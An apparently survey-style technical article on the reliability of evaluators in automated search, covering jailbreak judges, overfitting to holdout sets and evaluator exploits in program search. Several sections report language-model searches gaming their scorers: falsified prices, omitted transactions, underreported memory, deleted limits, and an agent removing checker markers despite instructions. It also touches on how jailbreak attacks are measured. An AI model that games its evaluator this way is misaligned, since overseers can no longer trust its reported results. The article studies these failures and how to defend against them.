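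The judges' errors also changed the ranking of the attacks. In the study's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate. This attack samples up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people also rated as harmful. After this correction, Best-of-N had the lowest rate.

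The correction assumes that the evaluation stops at the first flagged answer. If an attack produces several flagged answers for a request, the chance that at least one is real is higher than the precision. With 22% precision and independent errors, that chance would be 71% for five flagged answers and 92% for ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. The reversal shows that Best-of-N's lead was unreliable, but it doesn't show that Best-of-N is the weakest attack with its full budget.

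The "coin flip" in the title describes accuracy on answers that one judge had already flagged as successful jailbreaks, a set that excludes the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The four judges would be more accurate across all answers. However, an attack returns the flagged answers as its successes, so accuracy on them matters most for a published success rate.

The researchers also found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as an attack progressed. They think this is because attacks mostly stop a model from refusing and do little to make its answers more harmful. The design may hide some improvement in the attacks, since people saw only flagged answers. An attack could produce more of these over time without changing their average harmfulness.

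### One set of answers, four success rates

Judges can also miss real harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, each labeled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's dedicated classifier, and the other three were small general models given a short grading instruction.

The published figures imply that people rated 270 of the answers, or 45%, as harmful. The last column below is the success rate each judge would report, calculated from the same figures. *Recall* is the share of harmful answers a judge flags, or 1 − β.

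| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The classifier overstated the rate because it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. The general models understated it, in two cases so badly that a very vulnerable model would have looked almost safe. In a search loop, a judge that understated the rate this badly would also discard most of the real successes, so the search could not build on them.

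Gao recommends that papers multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the classifier, since 53% × 0.835 is 44%. For Phi-3.5-mini it gives 29%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 36%, because it leaves out the harmful answers the judge missed. Gao acknowledges that the method can't correct for low recall. Dividing by recall as well gives the right figure for all four judges.

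Precision is also hard to carry over to a new setting, because it depends on the share of answers that are harmful. Suppose the HarmBench classifier, with the same error rates, were used on an attack with a true success rate of 5%. The measured rate would be 20%, and the classifier's precision would be 24%. Multiplying the measured rate by the old precision of 83.5% would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The formula with α and β avoids this problem, but it still assumes that the error rates stay the same.

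The three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would judge. The classifier also had an advantage, because its developers built this set of answers to validate it.

Changing the judge model can shift published results just as much. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), the same attack had a success rate of 6% with one judge model and 88% with another given the same instructions. One typical mistake is to accept an answer on a related topic. When a model asked about misusing hacked devices explained how to investigate a hacked account, a language-model judge counted this as a success. Some older checks only search for standard refusal phrases, and one counted a warning against a dangerous act as a success because the warning contained none of those phrases.

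To judge whether an answer is harmful, Davis and colleagues propose having a language model read only the answer and reconstruct the request it would satisfy. Another model call writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something slightly different. A judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original request, or neither. The answer counts as harmful only if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

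For the attack with the widest spread, this reduced the difference between judge models from 82 points to 12. The method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses harmful answers that contain too little to reconstruct the request. Davis and colleagues calculate how far such errors can shift the measured success rate. If the request can be recovered from 50% of the answers, at most 20% of truly harmful answers hide it, and at most 5% of the others reveal it, then the true success rate lies between 47% and 62.5%. This range holds only while the error rates stay within the 20% and 5% limits, and a search that optimized the method's verdict would look for harmless answers that reveal the request.

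### Six evaluators on the same answers

Papers on jailbreaks usually check their own evaluator on their own data, which makes the evaluators hard to compare. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six common ones on two sets of answers with human labels. The first set has 400 answers, including refusals. The second has 330 answers and no explicit refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Five of the evaluators need a general language model, and Mu ran all five with a version of Qwen3.8-27B without safety restrictions. The sixth is the HarmBench classifier.

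JADES was the most accurate evaluator on both sets, at 92.3% on the first and 95.2% on the second. It splits the harmful request into smaller questions, finds the sentences that address each one, scores them separately and combines the weighted scores. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. Mu used the version of StrongREJECT that prompts a general model to check for a refusal first and then rate how specific and convincing the answer is. Evaluators that ask for a single overall verdict did worse. Because the underlying model was the same, the comparison suggests that breaking the judgment into parts helps.

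Accuracy can be misleading on the second set, where a judge that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. The evaluator from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was 85.5% accurate. The published percentages imply that it flagged 55 harmful answers and 30 harmless ones, and missed 18 harmful ones. It would therefore report a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the false alarms partly offset the misses. JADES flagged 67 harmful answers and ten harmless ones, and missed six harmful ones.

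These results look much better than the ones from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The HarmBench classifier judged about 88% of Mu's first set and about 90% of Gao's answers correctly, but its accuracy was close to 50% in Schwinn and colleagues' test. Easy refusals explain only part of the difference, because Mu's second set contains no explicit refusals and most evaluators still did well on it. Schwinn and colleagues also selected answers that another judge had already flagged, used different target models and attacks, and counted compliance as harmful even if the content was wrong. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

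Mu also points out that each set of answers comes from the developers of one of the evaluators. JADES and the first set have the same origin, so they may share assumptions about what counts as a success. JADES also did best on the second set, which the developers of a rival evaluator built, so shared assumptions are less likely to explain its results. Neither set shows how accurate JADES would be in a search that optimized for its score. Its false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9% were measured on answers from attacks that did not optimize against it.

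### A search that fooled its own reward model

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), an early system for automated jailbreak testing, shows what happens when a search optimizes the judge's score. It looks for a varied collection of prompts that make a model give unsafe answers. The system keeps a grid with one cell for each combination of risk type and prompt style. A language model rewrites prompts from the grid, the target model answers, and a new prompt replaces the old one in its cell if it does better.

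The first version scored each prompt by the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the target model's answer was unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts that worked on the target, but also prompts that led the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe. The texts were so unusual that they fell outside the range of both models' training data, and the grid filled up with prompts that did not work.

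Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the score with a comparison. A judge model, Llama 2 70B, compares the target's answers to the new and old prompts and picks the more unsafe one. It repeats this with the order swapped and takes a majority vote. They give two reasons for the change. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Also, once prompts reach a score's fixed maximum, the search can no longer use the score to rank them.

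A separate experiment in *Rainbow Teaming* supports the switch from scores to comparisons. The version that used scores from the Llama Guard classifier overfitted to that classifier and did worse when GPT-4 evaluated the results. This is the standard sign of an evaluator exploit, because a real improvement should hold up under a judge that the search has not used. Samvelyan described the comparison only as more resilient. A comparison shows which of two answers is less safe but not whether either is unsafe, so the team still needed GPT-4 and Llama Guard to measure the final success rate.

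The researchers checked both judges on 100 answers from the finished grids, which four of them also labelled. GPT-4 counted 66% as unsafe, Llama Guard 77% and the human labellers 70%. GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another (83%). However, 100 answers are too few to reveal small differences.

The success rates from the two judges differed more when the target model was harder to jailbreak. Against the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the success rate was 92% when judged by GPT-4 and 95% when judged by Llama Guard. With a system prompt that stressed safety, the rates were 51% and 74%. False positives from Llama Guard would produce this pattern, since they add more to the measured rate when fewer answers are harmful. GPT-4 may also have missed some harmful answers, and without human labels for each condition it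 is impossible to tell which judge was closer to the true rate.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure outside safety testing. A system called ACES generated programming puzzles to fill a grid with one puzzle for every combination of skills. A second language model read each puzzle's code and labeled it with the skills it required. In one experiment, the generator began adding comments to simple puzzles that falsely listed several advanced skills as required. The second model included those skills in its labels, and the grid filled with trivial puzzles labeled as advanced.

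The developers stopped this by removing the comments before the second model read the code. They could do this because the judge needed only the code, and a program can separate code from comments. In jailbreak testing, the text that may mislead the judge is the answer it has to assess, so testers can't remove it.

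## How should candidates be scored on data the search has not used?

The jailbreak researchers could tell that their search had fooled one judge because a second judge scored the results. Most projects instead keep the same evaluator and test on different cases. This check works only if the search never used those cases, so a validation set no longer qualifies once researchers have used its scores to choose a winner.

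A candidate's score on a set of cases is unbiased if the choice of candidate did not depend on those cases. A prompt selected for its validation score does not meet this condition. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) tested a search over recipes for building a prompt, some of which copied two, four or eight validation examples into the prompt. The recipes that copied more examples had inflated validation accuracy and poor accuracy on held-out questions. On an easier task, every recipe got a perfect score on both sets, so reusing cases is not always harmful.

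The usual failure is less blatant: a gain on the data used to select prompts disappears on new data. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes attempts to tune prompts for models that check clinical notes. New prompts gained five to seven points on the 20 consultations that decided which prompts to accept, but the gain disappeared on 47 held-out consultations.

### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

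Suppose each case gives a score between 0 and 1. For one candidate chosen before anyone saw the cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average over n independent cases misses the true value by more than ε. The limit is 2e^(−2ε²n). For k candidates, the chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of the k chances, or 2k·e^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

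error ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

for all k candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The table uses δ = 0.05 and gives the error in percentage points.

| Candidates | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.6 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

Scoring a million candidates takes only about twice as many cases as scoring 100 for the same guarantee. The bound is pessimistic because it holds for any spread of scores and any relationship between the candidates. If 100 prompts each have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 100 cases, the best score is about 11 points too high on average, roughly half of what the bound allows.

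### Why adaptive reuse is worse

The bound assumes that all k candidates are fixed before any of them is scored. In a search loop, each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, so the bound has to cover every candidate the loop might have produced. If the evaluator returns only one bit per round, such as "better" or "not better", k rounds have 2^k possible histories, and each can lead to a different candidate. Replacing k by 2^k in the formula makes the error grow like √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n). After 100 rounds on 1,000 cases, the error bound grows from 6 points to 19.

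*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that an attacker can reach this rate in machine learning competitions, where a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on hidden labels. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each label. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the combined list should score about 61% on the leaderboard, though it is right half the time on new cases. The best of the 1,000 random lists would score only about 53% on the leaderboard.

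An analyst can overfit a holdout set by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who looks for useful variables among 10,000 that are all pure noise. The analyst keeps those whose correlation with the label has the same sign in a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 cases each, then builds a classifier from the strongest 500. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier could truly exceed 50%. For 10,000 classifiers fixed in advance, the standard bound on holdout error would have allowed an error of only 2.5 points.

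A prompt optimizer's reuse of held-out data falls somewhere between scoring a fixed list of candidates and deliberately attacking the data. Reuse can be fairly harmless. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the public leaderboard in 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to say less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, hides the cases and treats each submission as follows:

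1. It computes the submission's score on the hidden cases.
2. If that score beats the displayed score by more than a margin η, it displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it displays the old score again.

If the margin is 5 points and the displayed score is 70, a submission that scores 73 leaves the displayed score at 70, while one that scores 76 raises it to 75. The displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, here 20, so a short list of when it rose and to what value describes the entire history. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough for the bound for fixed candidates to cover them all.

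The guarantee covers only the best true score so far, not the true score of every submission. After k submissions scored on n cases, the displayed score is off by at most a constant times (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability. For 10,000 cases and a 5-point margin, this bound is about 15 points after 100 submissions and 17 after 10,000. The one-bit argument above gives a tighter bound of 6 points after 100 submissions, but a useless 59 after 10,000. The Ladder's theorem is therefore useful mainly for very long searches.

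In practice the algorithm did better than its guarantee. Under the majority-vote attack, its error stayed about as small as chance alone would produce. The version tested needs no preset margin, because it requires each new best to beat the previous one by one standard error of their paired difference. On the photo-quality competition, it changed the order of only a few of the top ten submissions.

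The Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed to keep the error at a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten parallel searches that share a hidden set and pool their results are in the same position as one competitor with ten accounts.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues allow more questions by answering most of them from the training set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, has a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. It handles each candidate in three steps:

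1. It compares the candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than roughly T (the algorithm adds random noise to the threshold), it returns the training score.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout score plus random noise and subtracts one from B. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a prompt scores 80% in training and 78% on the holdout set, the search receives the training score of 80%, which shows only that the two scores are close. If a prompt scores 90% in training and 78% on the holdout set, the search receives a score near 78%, and the budget falls by one.

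The proof rests on *differential privacy*, a property of algorithms whose output hardly changes if one case in the data changes. Answers with this property reveal too little about individual cases for a search to fit them. As long as the budget lasts, all m answers are within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β if the holdout set has at least

n = O( (ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ))} )

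cases. Only candidates that overfit the training set use up the budget, so the number of other questions can be enormous.

The constants hidden in this formula are large. For 100 questions, an error of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiments than the proof requires. The method still reported accuracy to within its 4-point threshold on the 10,000 noise variables, and when 20 of the variables carried real information, the analyst found a good classifier.

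### Do current optimizers use either method?

No widely used prompt optimizer or program-search system appears to include the Ladder or Thresholdout. GEPA and OpenEvolve, for example, use ordinary scores. Part of the reason may be that prompt searches often use a few dozen validation cases, far too few for either method's theorem to give a meaningful guarantee. The stricter acceptance rules tested in self-improvement loops ignore small gains, as the Ladder does, but they came from other statistical traditions.

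The closest use of limited feedback is in a neighbouring field, where *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studied language-model agents that train machine learning models. Some agents received only the reply "improved" or "did not improve", and on all eight datasets they did about as well as agents that received full scores. This suggests that a search may lose little when it gets less feedback, although each result averages only three runs. In separate tests designed to provoke overfitting, the agents found that they could train directly on the validation data, so limiting the scores does not protect against overfitting if the search can read the validation cases.

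### A practical protocol

Before the search, a team should assign whole topics or families of instances to the training, validation and test sets, as the GEPA study of a research agent did, so that memorized answers can't raise the test score. For a heuristic, the equivalent is to hold out a whole distribution of item sizes. Related cases also carry less information than independent ones. If 500 tasks come in pairs whose results have a correlation of 0.5, they are only as informative as 333 independent tasks.

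The team should also score the starting prompt on the test set before the search, so that the final comparison needs only one more run. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* did this in a later campaign, with a rule that a prompt would be saved only if it beat the starting prompt on held-out data. None did. An earlier campaign with a looser rule had saved a prompt that later raised false alarms on 21.9% of new data.

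After the search, the team should rescore the best few candidates on fresh cases, because they were selected partly for lucky validation scores. Choosing a winner on those cases slightly inflates its score again, so the final score has to come from another unused set. Rescoring matters most when the evaluator is random. For example, the transaction-scheduling benchmark draws a new workload for every evaluation, so a program can score high because it drew an easy one.

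A *paired test* compares two prompts case by case. Suppose one prompt has 75% accuracy and another 70% on the same 400 cases. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 3.2 points and could easily be due to chance. If the prompts disagree on only 13% of the cases, the paired standard error is 1.8 points, and 36 wins against 16 losses is strong evidence that the first prompt is better. At the same disagreement rate, a paired test needs about 1,100 cases to detect a true gain of 3 points four times out of five.

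A smaller gain can be easier to confirm than a larger one. In 2025 work on rules for assigning treatments to people, Bastani and colleagues proposed choosing a rule partly by its chance of passing the later significance test. Applied to prompts, this approach favours a rewrite that gains 3 points and changes few answers over one that gains 4 points and changes many. The expected improvement is smaller as a result.

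Repeating the search with different random seeds shows whether the optimizer would find an equally good prompt next time, which more test cases can't show. Poudel and colleagues advise at least three seeds before claiming that one family of programs beats another, and call their own single long run "suggestive only". Three seeds give only a rough estimate. If gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average has a standard error of 1.7 points over three runs and about 1 point over ten. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) uses ten seeds per condition. It also cites an audit of 27 self-improving recommendation and ranking systems, which found no reports of how results varied between runs on a sealed test set.

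Finally, the team should open the test set only once, because changing the candidate and testing again would turn it into a validation set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that hides test cases from its agents but records the test pass rate after every iteration to detect overfitting. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses those pass rates to choose a version. In the paper's best example, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which the paper treats as evidence of generalization. But the held-out gain is a net change of two cases, which can easily happen by chance.

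### More candidates or more cases per candidate?

With a fixed number of evaluations, a search can test many candidates roughly or a few precisely. In the notation used earlier for the winner's curse, with s for the spread in true quality and σ²/n for the variance of the noise, the winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate is κ_k × √(s² + σ²/n). Multiplying by the shrinkage factor gives its expected true lead:

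true lead = κ_k × s² / √(s² + σ²/n)

The table divides 1,600 evaluations among candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points. The candidates are rewrites of one prompt, and any two of them disagree on 10% of cases, so σ² is 0.05. The last column shows how much of the measured lead is due to luck.

| Candidates | Cases each | True lead (points) | Luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
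| 4 | 400 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 100 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 50 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 64 | 25 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 3.6 | 12.4 |

Between 16 and 64 candidates, the winner's true lead hardly changes, while the part of its search score due to luck more than triples. A team that plans to publish the search score should therefore prefer fewer candidates and more cases. The choice matters much less if the team will rescore the winner on unused data.

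Scoring candidates in stages avoids wasting cases on poor ones. For example, a team could score 32 candidates on 25 cases, the best eight on 60 new cases, and the best two of those on 160 more, for a total of 1,600 evaluations.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, applied staging to whole search runs. A *harness* is the set of rules that determines which earlier programs a search builds on. With a budget of five full runs, their best schedule started 12 runs with various harnesses, then kept five after a quarter of the run, two at the halfway point and one after three quarters. It reached 85.75% on the study's average scale, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of a simple baseline. Scores at the halfway point predicted the final ranking well (rank correlation above 0.7 in 11 of 12 settings), but scores after a tenth of the run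 predicted it poorly. The researchers simulated these schedules by resampling finished runs. Because 85.75% is the best result from several schedules, it is probably slightly too high, but every schedule they tried beat the baseline on average.

### How reporting choices change the winner

The same problems affect claims that one search method is better than another. Papers in the field often report a single run. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran the three strategies from IBM's token audit 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 programs per run. The table gives the expected score of one run and the best score of all 40, with ranks in brackets.

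| Task | Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | EvoX | 1.19 (3) | 1.82 (1) |
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | OpenEvolve | 1.33 (2) | 1.52 (3) |
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | AdaEvolve | 1.50 (1) | 1.59 (2) |
| Heilbronn (× 10⁻²) | EvoX | 2.955 (2) | 3.523 (1) |
| Heilbronn (× 10⁻²) | OpenEvolve | 2.931 (3) | 3.388 (3) |
| Heilbronn (× 10⁻²) | AdaEvolve | 3.039 (1) | 3.498 (2) |

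A strategy with unreliable runs can rank last on a typical run and first on the best of many. Both rankings are correct, but they suit users with different budgets. Oved and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score for every combination of run count and iterations per run, which can be computed from existing logs. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, the best plan was four runs of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 iterations for OpenEvolve.

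The study treats the ranking at 40 runs as the correct one, but that ranking is a single draw, and one lucky run or one exploit can decide it. In the token audit, which removed invalid plans, the three strategies' best Cloudcast scores were within about 4% of one another, so part of EvoX's lead in this study may come from a plan that misstated its prices. On transaction scheduling, the study kept the incomplete schedules in its tables to stay comparable with earlier work. Its finding that AdaEvolve needs only 40 iterations on that task probably means the exploit appears by then.

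When researchers compare many methods at once, one can appear significantly better by chance. Gupta and colleagues tested 30 harnesses on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline always builds on the best program so far. The strongest harness did the same 80% of the time and otherwise picked a random earlier program. Its advantage over the baseline had a p-value of 0.023, which would normally count as significant. But if none of 30 independent harnesses were better than the baseline, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one p-value this low. After Holm's correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.678. The complete OpenEvolve recipe had the lowest score. With only five runs per harness and setting, the study could have missed modest real advantages.

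Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, argue for nearly the same baseline. At each step, their method draws 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far and keeps the winner. In their tests, archives, diversity rules and training the model during the search gave no significant benefit. Training raised the average score of the model's programs but lowered the best score, so comparing averages would have favored training. The maximum is the right measure for discovering a single object, while a user who can make only a few attempts would care more about the average.

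The time limit for each program also affected the results, and raising it from 5 to 20 seconds produced a particularly large improvement. The main comparisons used the 5-second limit, but the record circle packing came from a run with a 100-second limit. That record beats ThetaEvolve's strict packing by less than 0.00000001, and Beck and colleagues warn that at this precision even the order of arithmetic operations can decide whether a packing is valid. Each method was run with three seeds.

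Hill Sampling also never rescores its best program, even though rerunning it can give a different score. This is harmless for circle packing, because the search can save the packing itself. For a noisy score such as a prompt's accuracy, the same rule would preserve lucky results.

Any such comparison should include simple controls. Gideoni, Tang and colleagues found in *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* that randomly sampled programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They suggest that some of the credit belongs to the people who formulated the problems, because their formulations made the problems easier to solve.

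### When the evaluator is wrong on every case

Held-out cases remove the bias from fitting particular cases, but they can't expose an error that the evaluator makes on every case, as in the customer e-mail example. The schedule with 3 of 300 transactions would also have scored well on new workloads.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this for a related problem. Researchers who design rules for assigning people to treatments or places can't observe what would have happened under another assignment, so they often train a model to predict it. The optimizer then exploits the model's errors. A common safeguard is *sample splitting*, which uses half of the data to train the model for choosing the rule and the other half to train a separate model for evaluating it.

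Sample splitting works if the predictions are unbiased, but it fails if the model is *misspecified*, meaning its form can't represent the real relationship. Suppose a model that is too simple overestimates one group's chances of finding work in a certain city by 5 percentage points, so the optimizer sends the group there. A second model of the same form, trained on other people, makes the same error, so the gain appears real. This false gain can provably be arbitrarily large, even if the model is accurate on past data, stable and well calibrated. More flexible models can fail in the same way, because the methods that keep them from overfitting also bias their predictions.

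They then simulated a programme that matches refugees to cities, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%, and published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75%. The researchers also found 55 papers on such decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and all but two relied on predictions of this kind.

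The theorems concern predictive models of human outcomes, so they apply to search loops only by analogy. The analogy is close when a judge model scores both the search and the test, because testing on a second sample of cases doesn't remove the judge's errors. A false estimate doesn't mean that the true gain is zero. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams developed estimates that don't rely on a predictive model and used them to show real gains.

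## How can the evaluator itself be made harder to exploit?

When an evaluator is wrong on every case, someone has to repair it. Designers can limit what the search may edit, prevent candidates from accessing the measurement, reject incomplete work, or have a second agent read the code. Most of these safeguards also reject some good solutions.

### Limiting what the search may edit

A language model can change a program by rewriting the whole file or by sending a small edit that names a passage and its replacement. Cheng and colleagues found that whole-file rewrites made exploits more frequent and subtler. In both cases they describe, the deleted memory limit and the unsent cloud data, the model changed code it did not need to change. With small edits, a designer can put such code outside the editable region. The study supports small edits with these two cases rather than with exploit rates,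 so it is hard to say how much they help.

The software also has to enforce the editable region, which OpenEvolve did not do in the cache search by Poudel and colleagues. Besides the deletion that gave a cache policy its false record, another edit in the same run cut a data structure outside the region from 22 fields to 5. The proposed fix is about ten lines of code that reject any edit that targets code outside the region, plus a sentence in the prompt explaining the rule. The sentence alone would be a weak safeguard, since Sakana AI's self-editing agent removed its checker's markers despite instructions not to.

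Edit limits can't stop an exploit that works through the candidate's output. For example, a search can produce a scheduler that omits transactions or a Cloudcast plan that lists false prices by changing only the function it is supposed to rewrite. The limits also rule out improvements that require changes across a program. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small edits and allowing whole-file rewrites when the search needs more variety, after removing any code the search doesn't need from the file.

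### Keeping the measurement out of the candidate's reach

Evaluators often trust numbers that candidates supply. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules that decide which objects to drop from a full cache. Each rule had to report how much extra data it stored about every object, and the language model consistently wrote rules that underreported this amount. After 50 iterations, the best rules appeared to beat a simple policy of dropping the oldest object by 3 to 5.1%, but part of that gain came from the underreporting. An evaluator that measured the extra data itself would have removed that part of the gain.

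The same principle would have stopped the Cloudcast exploit. The candidate should get a copy of the inputs and return only its raw answer, and the evaluator should calculate the score from the original inputs. The candidate should also run in a separate process, without access to the evaluator's files. Python code can alter other functions in its own process, including the timer and the scoring function, so a candidate could tamper with even a correct scorer if they shared a process.

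Some tasks require the candidate to control almost everything. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, built a search around a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28, where the loss measures how badly it predicts the next word in text kept out of training. The search may rewrite any part of the training program, but the evaluator overrides certain parts when the program runs:

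- It sets the training and validation data, so the program can't train on the validation text or pick easier text.
- It fixes the length of the validation passages, because longer passages give the model more context for each prediction.
- It supplies the loss function, since a program could otherwise define a loss that is always small.
- It locks the masks that control which words the model can see, because a model that could see the next word would not have to predict it.

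In a run of about 900 programs, the best one finished in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the existing record. Real progress was therefore possible under the restrictions, but the result doesn't show how many exploits they stopped. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the loss function also rules out legitimate improvements to it. A designer could permit some of these improvements by allowing any loss during training and having the evaluator compute only the validation loss. The evaluator could also check the masks by changing a later word in a passage and confirming that the model's earlier predictions stay the same.

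### Gates and penalties

A validity gate rejects any candidate that breaks a stated rule. After the cache exploit, Poudel and colleagues added one for policies that choose tokens individually. These policies must return exactly as many token positions as the cache budget allows, with no repeats and none outside the text. The gate rejects any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score, so a policy that keeps every token can't be ranked.

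This gate could have rejected the project's best policy if it had been applied to every policy, because the best one keeps tokens in blocks of 20 and can't always match the budget exactly. The researchers gave block-based policies a looser rule. Another option would be to let any policy exceed the budget by up to one block, which would still exclude a policy that keeps every token.

Gates are easier to apply and audit when the evaluator logs a number for each constraint. In their token audit, Oved and colleagues had to rerun programs because most of the logs did not record how much work each program did, and seven of the Cloudcast winners could not be rerun. They note that storing one coverage number per candidate would have made the reruns unnecessary. A coverage number would still have missed the plans with false prices, so each constraint needs its own number.

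If a hard gate scores every incomplete schedule zero, a schedule with 299 of 300 transactions gets no more credit than one with 3, so the score can't guide the search toward complete schedules. Cheng and colleagues advise penalizing invalid programs instead of giving them zero, because failed programs can contain good ideas. In one of their searches, a program that had hit a 600-second time limit became the best of the run after a repair cut its running time to 2.6 seconds.

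A search can make up for a soft penalty with a higher score elsewhere. In their comparison of search strategies, Oved and colleagues found that OpenEvolve's best transaction scheduler omitted about 45 of the 300 transactions. Its schedule took 200 time units, compared with 227 for the best complete schedule. The benchmark's score is roughly 1,000,000 divided by one more than the schedule's time, so the incomplete schedule scored 4,973 and the complete one about 4,386.

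Multiplying each score by the share of transactions scheduled would rank the complete schedule first. But a program that omitted only five transactions would still beat it if doing so cut the time from 227 to 223.

Ranking candidates in two tiers avoids this problem. Every complete schedule ranks above every incomplete one, and incomplete schedules rank by how many transactions they lack. A schedule with 299 transactions therefore ranks above one with 3, but speed never makes up for a missing transaction. The drawback is that incomplete programs take up some places in the parent pool.

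### Review by a second agent

Some exploits don't break any rule the designer thought to write. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, address this with a system called Vesper. A coding agent writes each candidate, and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code in a separate session and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper removes flagged programs from the parent pool, so later candidates can't build on them.

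Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, with two runs per setting. The reviewer flagged 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex, or 16.6% when the writing agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs written by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The researchers conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but two models on one task are weak evidence for a general trend.

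The reviewer was always the smaller model, so in the second case it was judging programs written by the same model. The runs without a reviewer suggest that it flagged nothing because there was little to find, though shared blind spots could also explain it. Without a reviewer, the larger model's programs reached scores above ten billion, while the smaller model's best score was 2.636, which is plausible for a real packing.

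The benefit of the review is less clear. The researchers discarded every score above 3 from the runs without a reviewer after those runs had finished. The best remaining packing from the larger model scored 2.63599, the same as the best packing in the reviewed runs. The reviewed runs also produced about a quarter fewer candidates on the same token budget. For this task, a one-line filter worked as well as the second agent and used much less compute.

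A short calculation shows why such a filter is safe. The circles don't overlap and lie inside a square of area 1, so their total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, is at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(r₁ + … + r₂₆)² ≤ 26 × (r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 26/π

so the sum of the radii is at most 2.88. Any higher score proves that the evaluator has made an error. But the bound can't catch an exploit that scores between the best known packing, about 2.636, and 2.88.

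The second agent could help in that range, but its error rates are unknown. Ishibashi and colleagues report how many programs it flagged, but not how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. Even a low miss rate matters, because the search can select a single undetected exploit as its best program. If a run contains 26 exploits and the agent has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 94%. With a 1% miss rate, it is still 23%.

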